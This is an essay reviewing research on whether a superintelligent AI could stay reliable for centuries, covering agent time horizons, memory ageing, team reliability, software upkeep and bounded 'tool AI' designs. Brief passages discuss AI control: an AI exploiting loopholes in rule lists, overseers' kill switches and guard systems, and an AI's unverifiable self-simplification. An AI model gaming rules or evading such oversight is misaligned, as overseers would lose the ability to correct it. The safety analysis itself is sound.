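In general, if there are D disturbances and R responses, there are at least D/R different outcomes. The law assumes that the same response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, as in every column of the table. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller needs at least as many responses as disturbances. A medical AI that faced 1,000 diseases, each needing its own treatment, would need 1,000 treatments.

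Builders of lasting machines often keep their machines simple by shielding them from disturbances. Hillis's clock sits inside a mountain where the temperature hardly changes, so it needs few ways to correct for heat and cold. People would want a superintelligence to deal with new diseases, crop failures and wars, so its builders could not shield it from those.

A machine can have many responses without many parts, however. Twenty on-off switches have 2²⁰ settings, or just over a million. But specifying the right setting for each situation can take a long description. If the right choices follow no pattern, a table of them for a million situations needs about 20 million bits. But if they follow a rule, such as heating more when it is colder, one line of code may replace the table. Ashby's law therefore sets a minimum on how many different responses a machine needs, while the length of the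 machine's description depends on how regular the world is.

### What a capable agent has to know

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant went further and claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to a given state in the same way. A machine that took the same action in every state would meet that condition without containing any information about its surroundings.

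Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a better answer to the question of whether an AI could be generally capable without learning how the world works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that machines can behave intelligently by reacting directly to what they sense. If Brooks was right, a superintelligence might need to hold far less knowledge.

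Richens and colleagues proved that this shortcut does not exist for agents that can reach a wide range of goals with several steps. Their proof covers environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that never change. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, then its choices reveal P with an error of at most

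√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible. The error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, and at most 0.0075 if it can handle goals with 10,001 steps. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model.

The method resembles offering someone a series of bets. Suppose a robot sometimes fails to open a stiff door, and a researcher offers it two tasks. One requires the door to open at most 30 times in 100 attempts, and the other requires more than 30. The robot's first action shows which task it has chosen. A capable robot chooses the task it is more likely to complete, so the researcher can change the number 30, watch where the robot switches, and work out how often the door opens. The researcher doesn't have to look inside the robot, but the robot must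 contain this information, because it could not choose well without it.

The researchers also tried the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the conditions of the proof, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

An agent that aims only at the next outcome does not need such a model, because it has to know which action is best but not how likely each result is. Simple machines that react one step at a time are therefore still possible, but they would not help much in finding a cure for a disease or rebuilding a city's water supply.

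*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that sometimes act at random and cannot see everything. For these agents, the proof requires performance more than half as good as the best possible, and the estimates are less exact. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. Some of the goals in the proof are also strange because they concern facts the agent cannot observe, so it could reach them without knowing.

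A full table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another has 2,000 entries for 20 states and 5 actions. For a million states and 5 actions, it would have 5 trillion. Regularities in the real world would make the table far shorter. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also points out that an agent needs to model only what matters for its purpose. But a very large part of the world would matter to a superintelligence that worked in medicine, research and government.

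The formula also allows serious mistakes about rare events. Suppose each step is a year and a certain disaster has a 1 per cent chance each year. An agent that handles 101-step goals 90 per cent as well as possible could still treat the disaster as impossible, or as more than twice as likely as it is. A machine that serves for centuries would probably face several such disasters.

The assumption that probabilities never change matters most for a lasting machine. Over several centuries they would change a great deal, for instance as bacteria became resistant to drugs, so a useful agent would have to keep updating its model. A long description then does create moving parts, because weights that change every week can drift or become corrupted with each update.

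### A machine without an exact specification

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that engineers' methods carry over. Byrnes, now an AI safety researcher, was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

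High-reliability engineering, as Byrnes describes it, begins with knowing exactly what a thing should do in every situation that matters, and what conditions it will face. A sensor, for example, might have to report one quantity every few milliseconds with noise within a set limit. Engineers then build models that use the components' tolerances to predict how the whole will perform. They check the models against many tests designed to produce a lot of data, so that they have a chance to notice anything the models leave out.

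Byrnes then imagines an AI with Jeff Bezos's abilities whose job is to start and run a company. In 1994 nobody could have given Bezos a specification that led to Amazon's cloud computing business, because he and his employees only invented that kind of business years later. Much of the AI's value would likewise come from doing things nobody had thought of, so nobody could specify in advance what it should do.

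This is a problem for the reliability calculations too, because measuring a hazard rate requires a definition of failure. If nobody can tell whether the AI did its job on a given day, its hazard rate for that job has no clear meaning, however few parts it has.

Byrnes does not want engineers to give up on these methods. Very capable AIs will have to work the first time they act freely in the world, without a full test beforehand, as the solar probe's sensor did, and Byrnes thinks only these methods offer a real chance of that. The specification might have to describe an AI's motives instead of its actions, but Byrnes admits to not knowing how to write or test such a specification.

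One possible reply is that engineers need to specify only what the AI must not do, which one reader pointed out the law already does for people. Byrnes had already tried to answer this in the essay. He argued that a clever AI that kept to the letter of a list of prohibitions would find loopholes. For an AI that kept to the spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages, and nobody knows how to make an AI reliably follow either. Byrnes may dismiss long lists too quickly, because they can settle what "bad" means where people disagree. But his main concern is making the AI care about the list, and a longer list does not help with that.

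Another reader recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, who also worked on the experiment with 27 separately written programs. Engineers who use these methods list the outcomes they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. To keep lightning from ever striking a machine, for example, they make sure the machine is never outdoors in a thunderstorm. This reply is stronger than an appeal to the law because it does not rely on the AI's motives. But someone has to foresee the dangerous conditions, and that gets harder when the AI is doing something new.

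Anton Troynikov suggested that engineers could specify physical limits, such as how much electricity or computing power an AI may use. They could also build a switch that cuts the power to a data centre, even without knowing when anyone would need it. Such a switch can have an exact specification and very few parts. It would not help people notice that something had gone wrong, and they might be reluctant to use it once hospitals depended on the AI.

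A third suggestion was to make AI extremely reliable at small tasks first. Byrnes compared this to testing a car only on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car might work 99.99 per cent of the time there and still fail at high speed in cold rain.

The best evidence against Byrnes comes from current practice. As one reader noted, AI companies already write very long specifications of how their chatbots should behave, covering medical advice, weapons and much else. These specifications seem to help, and according to the same reader, they get longer and more complicated as the models become more capable. This suggests that a superintelligence would need a very long one.

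### Small models that solve hard puzzles

Unlike a company, a Sudoku has an exact specification. Each row, column and box must contain the digits 1 to 9, and anyone can check an answer in a minute or two. Very small AI models have beaten very large ones on puzzles of this kind.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes networks with 5 to 7 million weights, roughly one for every 100,000 in DeepSeek R1. The Sudoku network has two layers and applies them repeatedly to improve its answer, making 672 passes through a layer in total for each puzzle. After training on 1,000 very hard Sudokus and many shuffled versions of them, it solved 87 per cent of new ones. An earlier model with 27 million weights and a more complicated design solved 55 per cent. Doubling the small network's layers to four lowered its score to about 80 per cent, probably because the larger network fitted its few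 examples too closely.

Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, improved the scores without retraining. They added random noise so that the network produced many different answers to each puzzle, usually 100, and in most cases chose between them using the network's own estimate of which was correct.

| Puzzles | Weights | Solved without noise | Solved with noise |
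|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard Sudokus | 5 million | 87.3% | 98.75% |
| Five kinds of pencil puzzle | 7 million | 62.6% | 91.2% |
| Large mazes | 7 million | 83.8% | 87.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2, with two tries | 7 million | 9.7% | 9.7% |

Seven large models from early 2026 together solved only 55 per cent of the pencil puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if any one of them got it right. The small model cost about a tenth of a cent per puzzle, while the large ones cost an average of $2.66 per attempt. The test had only 49 puzzles, and large models have improved much since then, but the difference in size and cost is still striking.

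The small models are extremely narrow, however, and none of them can read a sentence. Sghaier and colleagues trained the pencil-puzzle network on nearly 100,000 examples of the kinds of puzzle in the test, many of them rotated, reflected or partly solved versions of the same puzzles. Each row of the table needed its own training run. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests, the design that worked best for Sudoku scored zero on mazes. The small model solved fewer than one in ten puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where each puzzle has its own rule that the solver has to work out from two or three examples.

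Both the successes and the failures are compatible with Legg's theorem, which allows a short program to excel at a narrow class of problems. For example, a program of about a page, with no learned weights, can solve every Sudoku puzzle by trial and error.

The small models suggest that reasoning can take far fewer weights than the largest models have. Much of a large model's size may go on storing facts, and a builder could try to separate reasoning from storage by giving a small reasoning network a large library to consult. The whole system would still have a long description, but people could read and correct the library much more easily than a file of weights. It is unclear how small the network could be, because it may need background knowledge to use the library, just as a person who has never studied medicine cannot do much with a medical library. The design would also add moving parts,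 since the network would need a search system and somebody would have to keep the library up to date.

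## Do today's AI systems become less reliable as they run longer and gain parts?

Many AI agents already have a searchable memory and software that updates it, so researchers can measure how reliable these agents are. The agents are only a few years old, and most tests cover hours of work or a few dozen sessions.

### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives agents software and research tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same ones. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. In METR's first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 15 minutes.

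Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, so that it is equally likely to fail in every minute of the task. The 50 per cent horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. If T is the half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is

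0.5^(t/T)

This equals 0.8 when t/T is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, so the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that gives 19 minutes, which is close to the measured 15 minutes given how noisy the data were. The 99 per cent horizon would be about 50 seconds.

A series system of many similar steps would produce a constant hazard. Ord took the constant hazard as indirect evidence that long tasks are made of many steps, any of which can ruin the whole, and that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes. People seemed to recover better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 0.4 per cent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 per cent.

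In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, the shape k:

0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for all the AI models, with most around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The predicted success rate at the half-life is 50% whatever k is, but it depends heavily on k for much shorter or longer tasks.

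| Shape k | Success at a tenth of the half-life | Success at ten half-lives | Longest task with 99% success, if the half-life is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 0.1% | 35 minutes |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 84% | 6% | 2 minutes |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 20% | 1.5 seconds |

The revision improves the outlook for very long tasks but worsens it for short ones that have to go right. The figures in the last column are especially uncertain. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody really knows the 99 per cent horizons, although much useful work needs at least that much reliability.

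The revision has a deeper problem, which is that each task in METR's data has only one length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour for some agent, the other half have a half-life of 10 hours, and the hazard is constant within each task. Lengthening the tasks from zero to 1 hour removes 28 per cent of the agent's successes. Lengthening them from 10 hours to 11 removes only 7 per cent of the remaining successes, because nearly all of those are on tasks with the 10-hour half-life. The hazard therefore appears to fall with length even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved the general result in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showing that the falling-hazard curves people had fitted to such data are equally compatible with a constant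 or even a rising hazard within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information, because if tasks differ a lot in difficulty, two runs of one task will usually both succeed or both fail. Zhao used METR's repeated runs in this way and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any analysis. For several of the strongest models, the results pointed to a rising hazard. But this method assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task.

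Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the last result by one number from a list and adds another. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 chains eight times each. It got the first 24 steps all right in 697 of the 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Three more experiments, one of them with a model from another company, gave the same result. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the question, which added only 144 tokens for the first model. So a long task can make even its early steps harder, and a curve of success against task length cannot distinguish that effect from a hazard that rises with time.

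Zhao also asked Qwen3-8B to do steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its error rate returned to about that of a short task. Dividing work this way may therefore help agents last longer, but someone has to know the correct value at step 24.

A few researchers have followed individual runs from beginning to end, which avoids comparing different tasks. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave eight mostly small or older models a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take the small reward or keep waiting for the larger one. About one in six of the 84,540 runs ended early. About 6 per cent ended at the start, far more than at a typical later step, so the risk of ending early seems to fall as a run continues. But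 the runs mixed different models and instructions, some telling the agent to act as a child who craved marshmallows, so the pattern may only reflect the weakest combinations ending first.

Even the unit of task length, the time a task takes people, is uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the doubling time barely changed. In 2025 METR put that doubling time at about seven months. Its latest update,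 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newer agents can clearly do longer tasks than older ones, but whether a given agent gets less reliable as it goes through a task is still an open question.

### Longer service

An assistant could do each task well and still get worse over a year because its notes fill up with old and similar entries. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built a test called AgingBench to measure this. They generated long histories for six kinds of assistant, including ones that track research papers, plan software, or manage a person's budget, diet and schedule. They combined ten memory systems with six models and did more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each, asking questions with known answers at set points.

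The model's weights stayed frozen from session 1 to session 50, and only the stored memory around the model changed. If we count an unaltered file of weights as one moving part, everything that aged was in the harness.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish four kinds of ageing. Compression ageing happens when an agent summarises its history to save space and loses a detail that someone later asks for. In interference ageing, the detail is still stored, but the agent retrieves a similar entry instead, such as one client's budget when asked about another's. Revision ageing happens when a fact changes and the agent keeps using the old one, such as a diet the user gave up months ago. Maintenance ageing comes from changes operators make to the system, such as replacing its model.

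The table gives the losses between sessions 8 and 50 for six of the memory systems, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the model.

| Memory system | Facts lost from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value | Extra facts lost after a model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search through raw transcripts | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |
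| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |
| Notes that the model manages | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Summary that the model rewrites | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Memory that the model consolidates | 97% | 17 points | 4% | none |

Systems that keep everything never lose a fact, but they often return an outdated one. Systems that rewrite their memory to fit a fixed space are usually better at keeping up with changes, but they forget facts that never changed. None of the ten systems was best on all four measures, but SimpleMem did fairly well on all of them. With Claude Haiku 5.5, its losses were 0, 4, 6 and 0, so an agent doesn't have to become much less reliable over 50 sessions.

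For the last column, Zhu and colleagues waited until session 30 to replace the model that maintained the memory, then compared the result with an identical run without the swap. Some swaps helped, such as replacing GPT-4o mini, an older model, which saved 21 points' worth of facts. In the worst case, a memory that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been consolidating lost 64 points more than it would have without the swap. A stronger model is not always a safer replacement, because the loss depends on how much the new model discards when it rewrites the old one's notes. Systems that search a store of records lost almost nothing, since the new model had no need to rewrite them. A record that nobody rewrites is about as close as a memory gets to a passive mechanism.

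Questions about the history itself were harder. For example, an agent has to combine many old entries to count how many times a budget has changed, and search-based memories could barely do this. Even a model given the whole history did worse as the number of entries grew.

These failures are also hard to notice. When Zhu and colleagues made requests that relied on a stored fact without stating it, such as an email to "my gym", accuracy dropped further. Most of the wrong replies still looked complete, and only a minority included a request for the missing detail. The histories were artificial, and neither GPT-6 Luna nor Claude Haiku is its maker's strongest model, so the exact losses are weak evidence about the best current agents. But even a far more capable model could fail this way if its search system never gave it the right entry.

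### The same task, five times

A lasting machine has to do its job repeatedly, and an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from ability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the adjustable randomness set to zero where possible. They also reworded the instructions, renamed and reordered the data, made a fifth of the tool calls fail, and asked each agent how confident it was.

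One of their 12 measures is outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on a task with frequency p scores (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are predictable. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

Overall reliability improved only a little across two years of new models. It rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks, though the models had become much better at both. Agents often failed at tasks they had just done correctly. Most handled broken tools and renamed data well, but many did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models broke rules less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better.

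Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. This modestly supports the rule of few moving parts, if having more ways to do a job counts as complexity. The evidence comes from two sets of tasks with one harness for each, and stronger models have come out since.

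Voting among several runs of an agent can correct errors that vary from run to run, but not a mistake that the agent makes every time.

### One agent or a team

Agents can also work in teams, in which each member is a model with its own instructions and memory. In late 2025, a group at Google and MIT led by Yubin Kim compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team and task. They gave each the same tools and a similar amount of computation.

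The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where different agents can look into revenue, costs and markets at the same time, a team with a coordinator raised the score from about 35 per cent to about 63 per cent. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Messages between the agents left less of their budgets for the problem. By the group's measure, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked the work. Teams also helped less, or did harm, once a single agent could already do about 45 per cent of the tasks.

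Two comparisons from 2026 also favoured single agents. Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela held the amount of reasoning equal on questions that require several linked facts, and single agents matched or beat teams. They argued that many reported gains from teamwork come from the extra computation teams use. A Stanford group led by Aneesh Pappu found that teams of agents with different abilities scored up to 38 per cent below their best member, even when the others knew which member that was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. Compromising also protected them when one member was trying to mislead the rest. For a system meant to last, it could be worth giving up some ability for protection against a single member that goes wrong.

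The strongest result in favour of many agents is from November 2025, when the technology company Cognizant used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle without an error. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils it. For each move, new agents saw only the current position, the previous move and the rule to follow, and they answered independently until one answer was three votes ahead. The system threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were often wrong.

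The arithmetic is von Neumann's again. Suppose that a single answer is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time. One agent working alone would make its first mistake after about 500 moves. With a lead of three votes, the chance that a wrong answer wins is

(0.002 / 0.998)³ ≈ 8 in a billion

which over a million moves adds up to less than 1 per cent. The cost grows with the number of moves times its logarithm, as in von Neumann's circuits. Giving each agent a fresh start also avoids the trouble that Zhao found when early steps belong to a longer task.

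But people had already divided the puzzle into identical moves and supplied the rule for choosing each one. A few lines of ordinary code could also solve it. Most of the work people would want from a superintelligence doesn't come in steps like these, and deciding how to divide it would be part of the job. When the work is divided poorly, the agents interfere with each other. Mert Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley examined records from seven multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure, including agents ignoring what another had told them and stopping before anyone had checked the result. Many of these were failures of interaction, like those Perrow described, and could happen even if each agent did its own part well.

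Adding agents makes a system more reliable when they check one another or do separate pieces of work, and less reliable when each has to take into account what all the others are doing.

### Software that has to keep changing

Agents have not existed for long enough to show what decades of upkeep do to them, but ordinary software has. In the late 1960s Manny Lehman, then at IBM, began studying how large programs change. With Les Belady he examined successive releases of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. The system kept growing, and engineers had to alter a larger share of its modules from one release to the next. Lehman eventually proposed eight laws of software evolution. The first two matter most here:

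1. A program in use in the real world must keep adapting, or it becomes less and less satisfactory.
2. As it changes, its complexity increases unless people do work to maintain or reduce it.

The laws apply only to programs that are part of the world they serve. They don't cover a Sudoku solver, which has an exact specification and never has to change. A tax program must change whenever tax law does, and it may also lead to new taxes, because a government is more likely to introduce a complicated tax once a computer can handle it. A superintelligent servant would be like the tax program, but to an extreme degree. If it cured most cancers, people would live longer, and it would have to deal with the pensions, housing and diseases of a much older population.

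The evidence for the first law is good. Studies of commercial and open-source programs have repeatedly found that programs people use keep changing and usually keep growing. TeX, a typesetting program that scientists have used since the late 1970s, is a partial exception. Its author, Donald Knuth, announced in 1990 that he would add no more features and only correct errors. People still use it, and its core has lasted without new features because they made their changes around it, by writing thousands of add-on packages and several extended versions.

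The second law is more doubtful. Lehman expected growing complexity to slow a program's growth, and the growth of several commercial systems did slow. But in 2000, Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu examined 96 releases of Linux, an open-source operating system, and found that its growth had been speeding up for years. Much of the new code was drivers, which let Linux work with particular devices and are largely independent of one another. Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson later studied 810 versions and found that total complexity had risen, but the average complexity of a function, one of the small units that make up the code, had fallen.

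The law is also hard to test because of the word "unless". If a program becomes more complex, that supports the law, and if it doesn't, a defender can reply that somebody must have worked to simplify it. The law is more useful as a warning about how much work it takes to keep a changing program simple. Linux has thousands of contributors, and people who reject untidy changes. A lasting AI would need similar upkeep for as long as it kept changing.

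A superintelligence could simplify its own code every night, perhaps far better than people could. But its overseers would have to trust that each simplification removed only clutter. A rule that looks redundant may have been added because of something that happened eighty years earlier.

### Replacing every part

An AI system that moves to new hardware every five years will move 60 times in 300 years. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of doing serious damage that nobody notices, the system has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through all 60 undamaged. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the risk per move would have to fall to about one in 570.

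Chips may be the easiest of these to replace. IBM's current mainframes can still run programs written for its System/360 computers of 1964, because IBM kept the same basic instructions while replacing the hardware that runs them. The builders of an AI could likewise define a very simple imaginary computer, write the AI for it, and have each generation of engineers make new chips imitate it. Running a network of weights is mostly multiplication and addition, so the definition could be short. The engineers would have to specify how to round every sum, since small differences can change an answer, and they would give up some speed. They could then check each move to new chips by running the old and new hardware side by side.

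Data formats cause more trouble. In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, a survey of England, by collecting a new survey on laser discs. By 2002 hardly any machines could read the discs, and specialists had to recover the contents, though the original book was still legible. AgingBench suggests that an AI's memory has a further weakness, because a new model may discard most of what the old one wrote when it rewrites the store, even if it can read all of it. On that evidence, the safest arrangement is to keep the original records unaltered and let each new model build its own index and summaries from them. However, the store would then grow for centuries, which would increase interference.

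Overseers are the hardest to replace. If a new group takes charge every four years, there will be 75 groups in 300 years, each with its own instructions. A corrigible AI has to act on the latest instructions, but many memory systems mixed up old and new versions of a fact within 50 sessions. In the 200-session runs, searching raw transcripts worked worse once a fact had more versions than one search returned. A short, separate record of who is in charge and which instructions are in force would avoid much of this confusion. It would not settle what an instruction means after the language has changed, or who the rightful overseers are after a civil war.

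Fifty weekly sessions represent about a year of service, and 200 about four years. Tests of this length can show that a kind of failure exists, and if it is caused by old material accumulating, we have good reason to expect more of it later unless someone intervenes. They can't reveal a failure that takes decades to appear. The measured rates also go out of date quickly. When GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, managed its own notes in AgingBench, it lost 76 per cent of the facts, against 9 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. Test results may not carry over even to today's work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that extrapolations of METR's 80 per cent horizon are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for research inside the company.

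The half-life curves imply that an agent would almost certainly fail at a task lasting centuries if nobody corrected its mistakes. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one working week and must work for 300 years, or about 15,600 weeks, on a single task that any serious mistake would ruin. Even with the shape fitted to people, 0.37, its chance of success is about one in 50 billion. In practice, people would check its work and correct mistakes as it went along, so success would depend almost entirely on the checks. If a serious mistake happens in one week out of ten and the checks catch 99 per cent of them, about 16 will get through in 300 years. For a 90 per cent chance that none gets through, the checks can miss only about one mistake in 15,000.

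## Could a bounded or tool-like AI keep the simplicity of a lasting machine?

Overseers have less to check when an AI does less. Several researchers have proposed AI systems that deliberately leave something out, mostly to make AI safer. They say little about machines that last for centuries, but engineers who build machines to last also start by leaving things out, so one design might make an AI both safer and longer-lasting.

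### What each proposal leaves out

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed leaving out the AI's ability to act. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of AI, for assuming that a very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky argued that a far more capable AI could work the same way. It would calculate which plan best met a goal and show people the plan and the reasons for it, but not carry it out. Most software worked like that in 2012. The industry has since moved towards agents, and Anthropic, which Karnofsky joined in 2025, sells them.

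In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single general agent. These are a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a superintelligence could. Drexler keeps the system that learns separate from the product people use. He also lists ways to limit a system from outside without understanding how it works inside, such as controlling what information it gets, keeping the model small, and restarting it from a saved copy so that it retains nothing.

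Practice in 2026 matches about half of this picture. AI companies do train a model in one place, test it and release a fixed version. But a single language model can now hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems, whereas Drexler expected broad abilities to come from combining specialists. He found it implausible that training a single system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving.

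Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build AI without goals. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part produces theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Asked whether a drug damages the liver, it might output a probability of 3 per cent. It would learn to explain what people write rather than imitate it, so a brochure calling the drug safe would count only as evidence that the manufacturer said so. A Scientist AI could also guard an AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm. Other software could then block the action if the chance was too high. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to develop the idea, is still a research group.

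Aguirre would accept any system that lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. An auction bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and the Go program AlphaGo is extremely capable but narrow. He thinks systems with two of the three properties are riskier and would take a lot of work to manage. He also admits that the properties are hard to keep separate, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. The leading systems of 2026 have gained in all three, since they cover most subjects and can work for hours without a person.

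### Comparing the proposals with the rule

The table compares each proposal with six features that would make an AI more like a lasting machine.

| Feature | Tool AI | AI services | Scientist AI | Aguirre's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Possible | Possible between releases | Possible between updates | Possible |
| No memory between uses | Possible | Possible for many services | Possible, apart from its theories | Possible |
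| No self-modification | Yes | Yes for each service, but some build others | Yes | Possible |
| One function | No | Yes for each service, no for the whole | One kind of answer, on any subject | Only if the system is narrow |
| Inspectable insides | No | Only the links between services | Intended | Only the links between parts |
| Few dependencies | No | No | No | No |

The first three features need no new science. An operator can keep the weights in storage that the AI cannot write to, delete each conversation when it ends, and give the AI no access to its own code. Together, these measures would prevent most of the ageing that AgingBench measured in stored memory.

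But removing an AI's memory often just moves it elsewhere. If a hospital keeps a patient's file and supplies it to the AI at each visit, the AI now depends on the file, and somebody has to keep it accurate. This is probably still an improvement, because people can read and correct the file.

None of the proposals gives a broad system one function. A translation service only translates, but people would want the whole collection of services to cover medicine, research and government. A Scientist AI only estimates probabilities, but doing so for any question would take such wide knowledge that it hardly counts as a single function.

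All four proposals fail on dependencies. A file of frozen weights is about as passive as a book, and people could probably preserve it for centuries, but it answers no questions until someone runs it. That takes chips, electricity, cooling and trained staff. Suppose that each of these four has a 90 per cent chance of remaining available through any given century, independently of the others. The chance that all four remain available for 300 years is

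0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

Tool AI depends on people even more than an agent does. If a tool makes 1,000 recommendations a day and a person needs five minutes to judge each one, judging them all takes 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. Each new generation of reviewers would also have to be competent, for centuries, even though the tool would be doing most of the thinking. But a tool is safer than an agent when it is neglected, because it does nothing if everyone stops consulting it.

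### Making the insides simpler

Inspectable insides are the hardest feature to get, because a typical neuron in a language model (a unit that combines numbers from other units into one) responds to many unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this by training language models in which almost every weight had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After each training step, their software kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, and it gradually reduced the number it kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

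The researchers trained the models on computer code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while the rest still did the task well. The part that remained is called a circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and deleting the few parts in a circuit ruined the model's performance on that task.

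The quotation circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and the model made that mistake when they tried one. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too. Builders of lasting machines also need to be able to find a failure by studying the design before it happens in service.

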